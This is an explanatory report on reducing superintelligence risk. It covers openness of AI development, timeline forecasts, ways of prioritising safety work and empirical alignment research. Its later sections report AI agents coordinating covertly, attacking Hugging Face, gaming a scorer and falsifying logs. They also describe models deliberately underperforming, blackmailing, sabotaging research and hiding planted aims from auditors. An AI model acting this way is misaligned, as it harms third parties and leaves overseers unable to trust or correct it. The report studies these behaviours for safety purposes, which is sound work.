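# Reducing the danger of superintelligent AI: what can be done now, and whether AI development should be open

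## What is the danger, and what would count as acting on it now?

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built one, but several companies are trying to. Many researchers, including some at those companies, think the result could be a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The practical questions are whether people can do anything today to make that catastrophe less likely, and whether publicly sharing AI research, code and finished models helps or hurts.

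The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), splits the danger into two problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems so that they do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people and institutions that such AI empowers to use it for the common good. The control problem is close to what researchers now mostly call "alignment", which means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend. The word also refers to the research on how to do so.

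Solving either the control problem or the political problem does not solve the other. If an AI system faithfully carries out its owner's wishes, the control problem is solved for that system, but the political problem becomes much worse if the owner wishes to rule a country by force.

The control problem is hard because developers do not program a modern AI system's goals directly. They reward outputs that score well, and a system can learn to score well in ways nobody wanted. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that grew out of a 2023 government summit, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. Developers can correct this behavior in a weak system, but they may not get the chance with a system that plans better than they do.

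Researchers usually sort the possible harms by who or what causes them. Loss of control means AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Misuse means people deliberately use an AI system to do harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Concentration of power means whoever controls the best AI, perhaps a company or a government, gains lasting power over everyone else.

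An action that reduces one of these harms can increase another. If a company lets only a few vetted staff use its best model, criminals can't get at it, so misuse falls, but those staff and their bosses hold a capability that no one else has. If the company gives the model to everybody, power is spread more widely but misuse gets easier. Bostrom adds that this kind of sharing helps rival developers catch up, which leaves the leader less room to slow down and work on control.

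### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Today's frontier models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight.

Bengio and colleagues describe how developers train a neural network. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. When its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights slightly to improve the next output. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model", which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any task.

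Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers train it further on chosen examples, which is one kind of fine-tuning, and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from people's preferences between answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. Finally, developers build a system around the model, with a chat window, tools it can use, and often a filter that blocks harmful requests and replies.

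Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, but its weights are a computer file that can be copied for almost nothing. When people use a closed model through the developer's service, they see only its outputs, and the developer can watch for abuse, refuse requests or close accounts. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model privately, leave out the filter, and fine-tune away any caution instilled in post-training, and the developer cannot recall the file. This is true whether the developer published the weights or a spy stole them.

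Developers can copy some of a model's capabilities even if its weights are secret. In a method called distillation, they train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", which they may be able to use only through its owner's service. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation helps developers catch up with the most advanced models, but it cannot advance beyond them because it needs a teacher to copy.

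### What can be open

People often argue about whether AI should be "open" as if it were a single yes-or-no choice. Bostrom calls openness "a vector with multiple dimensions", each of which comes in degrees. Even a laboratory that published all its papers and code could go further, he points out, by putting always-on webcams and microphones in its meeting rooms. The main choices are these:

| What a developer may share | What outsiders can then do |
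| --- | --- |
| Science: ideas, algorithms, results | Reproduce the work and build on it |
| Source code | Run the developer's software without having to rewrite it |
| Data | Train on the same material, or inspect what went into a model |
| Model weights | Run, copy and alter the finished model |
| Safety techniques | Use the same safeguards, or look for holes in them |
| Capabilities: what systems can do now, and what the developer expects soon | Prepare, regulate, or try to catch up |
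| Goals, plans and governance | Judge whether to trust the project |

Bostrom's list does not include weights as a separate item, although much of the later dispute has been about them. Companies can choose separately what to release. For example, a company can publish its safety methods and keep its weights secret. It can also release its weights but withhold the training data and training code, as is usual for what this report calls an open-weight model. Many people call such models "open source", although that term suggests that more has been released.

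### How close the danger is

At the end of 2026, the argument about timing depends largely on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. Part of this is already happening. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out ways to track it in September. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, the company's AI, Claude, led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. None of the measured work ran entirely without people. Anthropic gathered some 15,000 tasks from internal records and had Claude itself rate how far AI had automated them.

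Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes regular updates, now expect advanced AI sooner than they did. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one member's median date for AI that a company would value above its entire staff of software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. As recently as August, even the member who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They now put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

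The biggest reason the group changed its mind was an estimate by the independent evaluator METR of how much AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. The group's own model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up so soon. That is a reason to take the news seriously, but also to treat the group's next forecast with some caution, since they wrote it quickly and have not worked out why the model went wrong.

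Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the last step, from AI that automates AI research to AI that is better than people at nearly everything. That step may depend on things that faster research does not supply, such as data from other fields, and METR did not study whether it does. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but does not claim to have shown that it exists. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts an earlier step too. He notes that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they ship only moderately faster and still need engineers, because the work that is hardest to specify stays with people.

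These objections are good reasons not to treat 2027 as settled, but they are weaker reasons to relax, given the recent record. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and Todd himself had all expected slower progress. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly expected progress to be faster than it was, and they were not far off. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks it possible but unlikely that people lose control of the future that year. Mowshowitz concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.

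### What acting now can mean

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, sorted the possible responses by how directly they address the problem. Direct work tries to solve it through technical research, political action or the development of particular technologies. Strategy work tries to find out which direct work would help, by modelling the situation and predicting the effects of different interventions. He called the rest "meta-work". It consists of earning money, gaining skills and building a community, which should be useful whatever the strategists conclude.

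The boundaries are fuzzy, as Muehlhauser admitted. Raising public awareness can be a way to gather funds one year and a political campaign the next. But the division explains why someone might reasonably spend years on AI risk without working on an AI system. Most researchers in the field in 2012 were unsure which interventions would help, so they concentrated on strategy. Muehlhauser's list of direct options reflected that uncertainty, with entries for regulating, accelerating and banning advanced AI, each followed by "Or not?" At the time he knew of no group pushing for regulation or a ban. By November 2026 Lifland and colleagues were calling for an industry-wide pause, to be followed by an international agreement.

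Forecasts that superintelligence will arrive soon also change how useful each kind of work is. A student's plan to spend eight years becoming an expert makes sense if superintelligence is twenty years away, but the student may be too late to help if it is two years away.

One principle for choosing direct work is differential technological development, a term Bostrom introduced in 2002. It holds that people should speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, because they can rarely stop a technology for good but can often influence which technologies come first.

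A hypothetical example shows why the word "relative" matters. Suppose a dangerous AI capability is five years away and the method for controlling it is six. If all AI research went twice as fast, the capability would arrive in two and a half years and the method in three. The capability would still come first, and governments would have half as long to prepare for it. If only the control research sped up, by a quarter, the method would arrive in 4.8 years, shortly before the capability.

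Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon applied the principle to AI in 2012, when they recommended accelerating safety research relative to capabilities research. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt disagreed. They argued that AI would be safer if it came sooner, and that practical work was in no danger of outrunning thought about its ethics because progress towards human-level AI was slow, a premise that looks much less plausible now.

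A harder problem is that some research advances both safety and capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is an alignment technique, since it trains a model towards what people say they want. It also helped turn base models into chatbots that people would pay for, which helped finance the next round of more capable models. People who fully accept the principle can still disagree about whether that work should have gone ahead.

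## How do researchers judge whether an action would help?

Settling a dispute like the one over reinforcement learning from human feedback would require estimating how much an action changes the chance of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Nobody can measure that, so researchers usually break the estimate into parts they can guess at separately.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets out the best-known way of doing this. 80,000 Hours is a charity that gives career advice, and it credits the first version to Open Philanthropy, a large funder that now calls itself Coefficient Giving. The aim is to estimate how much good one more person, or one more dollar, would do on a given problem. The estimate has three factors:

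- Importance, or "scale": how much better the world would be if people solved the whole problem.
- Tractability, or "solvability": what share of the problem people would solve if they doubled the effort they put into it.
- Neglectedness: how little effort is going into it already.

As ratios, the factors multiply so that the units in the middle cancel:

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort ÷ extra person or dollar) = good done ÷ extra person or dollar

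80,000 Hours considers how neglected a problem is because it assumes diminishing returns. People take the best opportunities first, so those who join later are left with worse ones. More specifically, 80,000 Hours assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of effort solves about the same share of the problem. Going from 100 people to 200 then achieves as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so each newcomer does about ten times as much good in the smaller field.

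In this example with invented numbers, someone must choose between a job protecting AI companies from theft and a job campaigning for an AI law.

| Invented figures | Security job | Campaign job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in the chance of catastrophe if people solved the whole problem | 2 percentage points | 4 percentage points |
| Share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve | 10% | 5% |
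| People already working on it | 1,000 | 250 |
| Extra effort from one more person | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Fall in the chance of catastrophe from one more person | 2 in a million | 8 in a million |

For the campaign, if a 100% increase in effort solves 5% of the problem, a 0.4% increase solves about 0.02% of it, and 0.02% of four percentage points is 8 in a million. The campaign looks four times as good as the security job even though its problem is harder, because that problem is twice as important and has a quarter as many people working on it. Strictly logarithmic returns would make both results about 1.4 times as large but wouldn't change the ranking.

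Suppose the law might backfire, perhaps by restricting careful companies while careless ones move abroad. If the campaign has a 60% chance of doing the good in the table and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, its expected value is 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 8 = 1.6 in a million, so the security job has the higher expected value. If the possible harm were 1.5 times as large as the possible good, the campaign's expected value would be zero.

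80,000 Hours' scoring system cannot represent an action that makes the problem worse. It gives each factor a logarithmic score, where two extra points mean ten times as much, and the user adds up the scores. The lowest score for tractability stands for solving 0.01% of the problem, and no score could stand for a negative amount because negative numbers have no logarithm. Anyone who applies the method to AI has to account for the chance of harm separately.

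The scores are also rough. 80,000 Hours treats a gap of three points or less as a close call, and the campaign's fourfold advantage came to only 1.2 points. Tractability is usually the hardest factor to score, because scoring it requires predicting the future rather than counting staff or money.

For a similar reason, Coefficient Giving, the funder that started this approach, now gives tractability less weight and importance more. Its *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) explains that a problem that looks hopeless in year two may look tractable by year five. For example, Coefficient Giving was an early backer of the campaign for more housing in American cities, which later won big changes in New York and California. The lesson may not carry over to AI, because year five would be too late if the forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are right.

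### Two other ways of choosing

In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, asks two questions about each kind of work instead of multiplying estimates. The first is whether a small improvement in that work would noticeably raise the odds of success. The second is whether a big enough success would put people in a very good position even if the other efforts were going badly.

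Alignment research does well by this measure. A little progress might be enough if the first human-level systems are easy to align. A cheap method that kept working on far more capable systems could leave aligned AIs heavily outnumbering misaligned ones. Safety standards also do well. Even a vague voluntary standard would make it awkward for a company to release a system it couldn't show to be safe, and governments might later write the standard into law and enforce it abroad.

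Security passes only the first test. Karnofsky thinks a handful of very good specialists could make theft much harder, but he can imagine only a "somewhat far-fetched" case in which security alone would be enough.

Karnofsky's fourth kind of work, helping an AI company that is more careful than its rivals, is the most disputed. Such a company could pay for safety research and set an example, and if it got several months ahead, it could use its own AI to work on alignment. But he also thinks it could do almost unlimited harm, because its leaders can always argue that they must move fast now to do good later. He discloses that his wife is president and a co-founder of Anthropic and owns significant stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

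The playbook assumes that humanity has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if safety efforts barely grow. Many people in the field disagree. Those who think failure is the default want a plan in which several hard things all go right. Suppose three independent efforts each have a 10% chance of success. If any one of them is enough, humanity's chance is about 27%, and raising one effort's chance to 20% increases it to about 35%. If all three must succeed, the same improvement raises humanity's chance from 0.1% to 0.2%. Small improvements are then close to useless, and people would do better to look for something that improves the odds of all three efforts at once.

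Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, starts from the disagreement itself. Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk* (2026), looks for actions that help, or at least do little harm, on many views of the problem. He then asks which of these are most neglected for the good they could do, especially in the most dangerous scenarios. He ends up with eleven priorities:

1. Speed up alignment and control research before AI itself speeds up AI research.
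2. Make clear what AI can already do, through outside testing and better tracking of computing power.
3. Agree on red lines and plan emergency responses, including an off-switch.
4. Work out now how an international slowdown would operate, so that it is ready if governments want one.
5. Keep any one person, company or country from dominating, and work towards a treaty that shares the benefits of AI.
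6. Make it harder to steal models from AI companies.
7. Prepare for engineered pandemics with wastewater monitoring, better protective equipment, air filtration and fast vaccines.
8. Study what comes afterwards, such as how to treat digital minds and how to govern space.
9. Get ready to use AI for all of the above.
10. Make more people understand the risks, and train them to help.
11. Improve this list.

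This method deals with the 40% problem more directly than the other two do. It rules out any action that looks disastrous on even one serious view of AI before considering how neglected the action is, which is why Todd's fourth item is about preparing for a slowdown and not about an indefinite pause. But if one of the contested views is correct, the method may exclude the best action because people who reject that view consider the action disastrous. The result also depends on whose views count. Todd looked for agreement among the people he most respects in the field, and someone who respects different people might write a different list.

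Todd estimates that thousands of people work full-time on such priorities, while more than 100,000 are speeding AI up. If "thousands" means 3,000, someone who moves from the larger group to the smaller one increases the smaller group by about 0.03% and shrinks the larger one by at most 0.001%. If returns are logarithmic, this is a reason to expect joining the first group to help more than merely leaving the second. Only tens of people worldwide work on the eighth priority, which makes it far more neglected than the rest.

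### What specialists say when asked

When progress on a problem needs new techniques, 80,000 Hours suggests scoring tractability by judgement, ideally with help from an expert survey. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, ran the first survey to rank a broad list of technical research areas on both importance and tractability. It invited 515 researchers, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025 (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025, *Expert Survey*).

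The list had 105 areas. Respondents picked the broad categories they knew about, then rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that spending about $10 million more over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings, so the highest possible score was 25.

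| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product | Raters per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
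| *Bottom three:* why oversized networks still work on new data | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3 |
| Why training algorithms favour some solutions over others | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 | 3 |
| How a network's error varies with its weights | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

The highest-scoring areas are mostly ways to find dangers rather than remove them, and the lowest-scoring areas are theoretical. Some areas, mostly in security, scored high on importance but low on tractability with this amount of funding. For example, strengthening the controls on who can access a model scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability.

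The exact order means little. Forecasting new abilities came first, but only three people rated its importance, and it would have come third if one of them had chosen 4 instead of 5. Detecting hidden abilities came sixth, and that result is more reliable because 16 people rated it and agreed unusually closely.

Another 29 areas got too few ratings to rank. They included methods for keeping AI from concentrating power and tests of whether AI can automate AI research, a question that forecasts of superintelligence now largely depend on. The threshold of 100 deaths is also a limitation, because a respondent could give the highest rating to work that would prevent an industrial accident but would not reduce the danger from superintelligence.

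Surveys from 2026 asked different questions. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, had 14 experts from industry, government and civil society rate the importance of 68 security projects, and seven others estimate how much effort each would take. Their formula is a cousin of the one above:

cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last term is neglectedness. If four groups already work on something, a fifth gets credit for a fifth of the result.

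Only two projects ranked in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness, and one of them was developing ways to audit the security of AI companies. A national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI scored highest for importance, at 46.89, but only 0.18 for cost-effectiveness. A shared library of security guidance was the most cost-effective, at 2.29, but scored just 8.75 for importance. Hardware that shields a model's weights while the model runs ranked fourth for importance but scored 0.02 for cost-effectiveness. O'Brien and colleagues' respondents also placed this hardware among the important but difficult areas, though both samples were small.

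Gekker and colleagues counted the top importance rating as 100, the next as 10 and the lowest as −10. A project can therefore score below zero, which is impossible on 80,000 Hours' scale, but a few enthusiastic experts can also raise its score a lot. If three experts out of ten give the top rating and the other seven give the next one, the project averages 37, compared with 10 if all ten give the second-highest rating. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security tests and audits, and they disclose that it could profit from the recommendations. Independent reviewers checked the paper for bias.

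The third survey, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026), covered politics as well as research. Its 59 respondents all attended a summit on existential risk, or "x-risk". In February, 43 of them said the field should put more effort into preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, respondents leaned very slightly towards less effort on preventing AI itself from taking over, almost entirely because of those who expected human-level AI later. Respondents also chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. They chose advocacy and policy most often, while technical safety research came tenth out of 14, chosen by 15%.

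These answers don't mean respondents thought technical research unimportant, because the question was about extra resources and at least one respondent said they had based their answer mainly on what seemed neglected. A commenter's more basic complaint was that the organisers had invited people from one cluster of opinion and recommended memos promoting the priority that came top. The organiser replied that attendees held a wide range of views and had voted the memos up themselves, and that many had probably answered before reading them.

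In a much larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues drew on 272 experts, who put the likelihood of catastrophic harm above 10% for several risks, including concentration of power, even with practical safeguards. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how feasible or effective particular safeguards would be. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) collects points of broad agreement among researchers, so it is closer to Todd's approach than to a survey.

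### How far to trust the answers

Researchers can compare malaria treatments by counting deaths, but they have no such check on any of these methods. They won't know whether an action prevented an AI catastrophe until the danger has passed, and perhaps not even then.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, argue that people often improve a future they can't foresee in detail, for example by saving for retirement. They also think it is a mistake to demand that every researcher show how their work would directly prevent a particular disaster. In other dangerous industries, accidents have many contributing causes, such as managers' attitudes and the cost of safety features, and work on those can help without fixing any single fault. I find nothing wrong with this description of accidents, but accepting such indirect benefits as a justification makes useless work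 harder to spot, because almost anyone can claim that their project improves a safety culture.

Self-selection is a more ordinary problem. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had published on the topics in the list, then asked them to rate the fields they knew, so specialists were often judging their own specialities. They argue that this applied to every field and so should bias the scores more evenly. The few people who chose to rate the theory of deep learning gave it a low score, placing it at the bottom of the table, which supports this argument a little. But the argument doesn't address who was missing from the survey. Only one respondent reported working mainly for a government, although governments may have to pay for much of the security work that was rated important but difficult.

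Safety research can also speed up AI development. One of O'Brien and colleagues' respondents worried that research in the area that ranked first, which predicts new abilities, may also help developers produce them. The respondent suggested directing the money to independent researchers and academic laboratories. Hendrycks and Mazeika would apply differential technological development to individual projects, judging each by how it changes the balance between safety and capabilities rather than by its safety benefits alone.

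Karnofsky argues that one cautious person joining an AI company can have little effect on the pace of development, because most of the people building AI don't share the worry about extinction and will carry on regardless. This argument is more convincing for a single employee than for a whole line of research, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Todd concludes that "Anyone who's confident what they're doing is helpful is wrong." In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews from 2024, a handful of respondents thought the field spends too much time on theories of how its work will help.

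Sometimes, though, people can easily find out whether an action does harm. In the invented campaign, if trying the law in one state would show whether it backfires, with almost no delay or harm, someone could join the campaign if the trial went well and take the security job if it didn't. The expected value of this plan is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6 in a million, nearly three times that of taking the security job straight away. Not every action allows a trial. A researcher who publishes a safety method cannot take it back after learning that it mainly speeds up capabilities.

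## Can work on today's models make far more capable ones safer?

Researchers can test safety methods only on existing models, which are much weaker than the systems people worry about, so a common objection is that the work comes too early. Today's models may be too primitive for researchers to learn much from them, or what researchers learn may no longer hold once a model is strong enough to take over.

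Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks the complaint that models are too primitive to learn much from was right in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that researchers would have had little use for the extra time from the pause some people were calling for that year. Models could not yet act coherently on their own or do much deceiving or hacking, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models do all of these things, and he now expects that even an extra year or two of alignment work would greatly reduce the risk.

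This may understate the value of the earlier work. Developers were using reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2023, and they still use it on far more capable models. It also still has the same main weakness, which is that a model rewarded for pleasing people may learn to please them when it shouldn't.

A harder objection comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to the teaching site Ethics Unwrapped, their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concludes that nobody really knows how to align advanced AI, so a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains why testing doesn't solve this. Up to some point, people can watch a method fail and learn from it, but after that "failure kills the observer". Even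 if AI improves gradually, a method still has to work past that point without having been tried there.

Suppose a company tests a model 100 times for signs that it is hiding a plan to seize power, and an aligned model always passes. If a model with such a plan slips up in 5% of tests, it has only a 0.6% chance of passing them all, so a clean record is strong evidence that the model has no such plan. If a more capable model with such a plan slips up in only 0.1% of tests, it has about a 90% chance of passing them all, so a clean record provides almost no evidence.

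A Lawfare review of the book objects that Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled how hard alignment is. In a discussion of *The Problem*, an essay on the same argument, one commenter guesses that three years with roughly human-level AI would make a takeover about three times less likely. I think the argument shows that good test results can't guarantee safety, but not that the methods will fail. Whether a method fails depends on what it relies on, and whether a superintelligence would leave that in place.

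### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability became an unplanned experiment in loss of control. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that use tools and work through long tasks by themselves. Each was supposed to be isolated from the others. By accident, some had tasks they could not complete honestly.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, reconstructs what followed. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, mostly about how to cheat. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own results but give the group useful information.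 About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Nobody had asked the agents to do this. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined anyway, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Leech and Fraser (*Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack*, 2026) point out that OpenAI, in its official account, instead described the agents as looking for answers. They also note that about 50 agents declined to join and none alerted a human.

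At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed interest in tampering with the record of their actions. About 7% of the records contained falsified entries, although the ones METR found were all small trials. In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people; their target was the scorer. This resembles what OpenAI calls reward-seeking, in which a model pursues what it thinks its grader rewards instead of what its designers intended.

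The incident supports Amodei's reply. No 2023 model could have done this, and METR had some 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning to study. The incident also gives Yudkowsky and Soares some evidence for their view. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, but OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity on its own network until July 19. People learned from this failure because the damage was small. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could hijack computers across the internet. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators for Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning that might be the last.

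METR's inquiry has large gaps. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI systems that were often unreliable. By agreement with OpenAI, they did not examine the questions that matter most for designing a remedy: how the behavior arose in training, how to fix it, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### Training models not to deceive

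In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, put OpenAI's model o3 through scenarios that gave it an incentive to misbehave. o3 sometimes wrote that a scenario looked like a test, and this affected how it behaved. OpenAI's follow-up paper, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), traces where such remarks came from. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya looked at versions of o3 saved during the stage of training that improves its abilities, before any safety training. Over that stage, the share of responses to alignment tests that mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training itself included no alignment tests.

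They then compared the last of those versions with the o3 that OpenAI released after alignment training. In one scenario, where the model is under pressure to falsify a log, misbehavior fell from 95.2% of runs to 0.7%, and reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model came to behave well for good reasons or just stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

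Other scenarios went less well. In one, the model learns that a high score on a quiz will stop its developers from deploying it, so it has a reason to do badly on purpose. Misbehavior rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, and reasoning about graders more than doubled, to 54.5%. On an impossible coding task, such reasoning fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

Anthropic has had more success by changing what the training teaches. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how often Claude Sonnet 4, when given invented dilemmas, would blackmail people, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained it on different material. The amounts of material are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

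| Training material | Amount (millions of tokens) | Misbehavior afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Claude resists temptation in very similar dilemmas | 30 | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning in the answers | about 29 | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 | about 1% |
| Claude advises users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 | about 1% |

The last row is the most encouraging because the training was very different from the test. In training, Claude gave advice in a chat and never faced the temptation itself, yet it behaved better when tempted in the test. This model also did best on a broader automated check of its behavior. Training on near-copies of the test improved Claude's behavior on the test but not much elsewhere, which is dangerous because it hides the problems that remain. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had that kind of training, almost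 never resorts to blackmail but misbehaves in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's "constitution", Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, and on stories about admirable AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They found that such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning.

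For any of this to protect people from a superintelligence, the model would have to apply what it learned in situations no one has imagined, and keep doing so through much more training to raise its abilities. Kutasov and colleagues' results are some evidence that it can. The o3 results are evidence against it, because training for ability produced the reasoning about graders. In July, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* still described frontier models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

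### Looking inside for hidden aims

If a model's behavior and written reasoning could both be misleading, developers might do better to examine the calculations inside it, which is the subject of interpretability research. In 2025 Anthropic ran an exercise in which researchers trained a model to game its rewards and conceal this aim. Four teams who had not been told the aim tried to discover it, and three succeeded.

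That result is hard to build on, because people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and the single model with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behavior by training on either example conversations or documents that described it, and they trained the models not to confess in two ways, which gave four versions of the model for each behavior.

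The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second AI to write many varied pieces of text for the model to continue, and the continuations often revealed the secret.

The tools that did look inside were less useful. On models that had learned their behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with conversation alone. One tool that altered a model's internal state to make it more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%, because the model often admitted to faults it didn't have, which misled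 the investigator.

Some of this was the investigator's fault. In one case a tool picked up signs of competitive programming inside a model whose secret was cheating on programming tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. A better investigator might get more out of the same tools.

The models were probably easier targets than one whose aims had developed by themselves, though. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behavior with a small amount of narrow training, which tends to leave clear traces. An aim that developed over months of training might be spread more thinly through the network. Interpretability could work on a superintelligence if its aims still left traces that people or trusted AIs could read, and if it couldn't disguise them. But a modest amount of training against confession defeated the present tools, which is a bad sign because nobody had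 trained those models to hide from interpretability.

### Stopping cheating from spreading

Models often learn to cheat during training, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. In 2025 Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and pretend to be aligned (recounted in Jose and Stastny, 2026, *Shallow Beliefs*). The best remedy was to add a line to the training prompts saying that cheating was acceptable in this case. The models still cheated, but they didn't become worse in other ways. The usual explanation is that a model which cheats with permission isn't learning to break rules.

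This method is called inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3 70B and 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so only cheating could pass them. They scored each model for misbehavior in other settings, such as blackmailing someone to stop a new monitoring system or framing a colleague. Over five training runs, the models that cheated without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher is worse. Models that cheated with permission scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

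The two researchers also tested whether developers could prepare a model in advance, which would help if they didn't control its later training. They trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find and fix flaws. It came to speak well of cheating and defended that opinion when challenged. But once it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, which was worse than with no remedy. A model can apparently profess a belief convincingly without that belief controlling how later training changes it.

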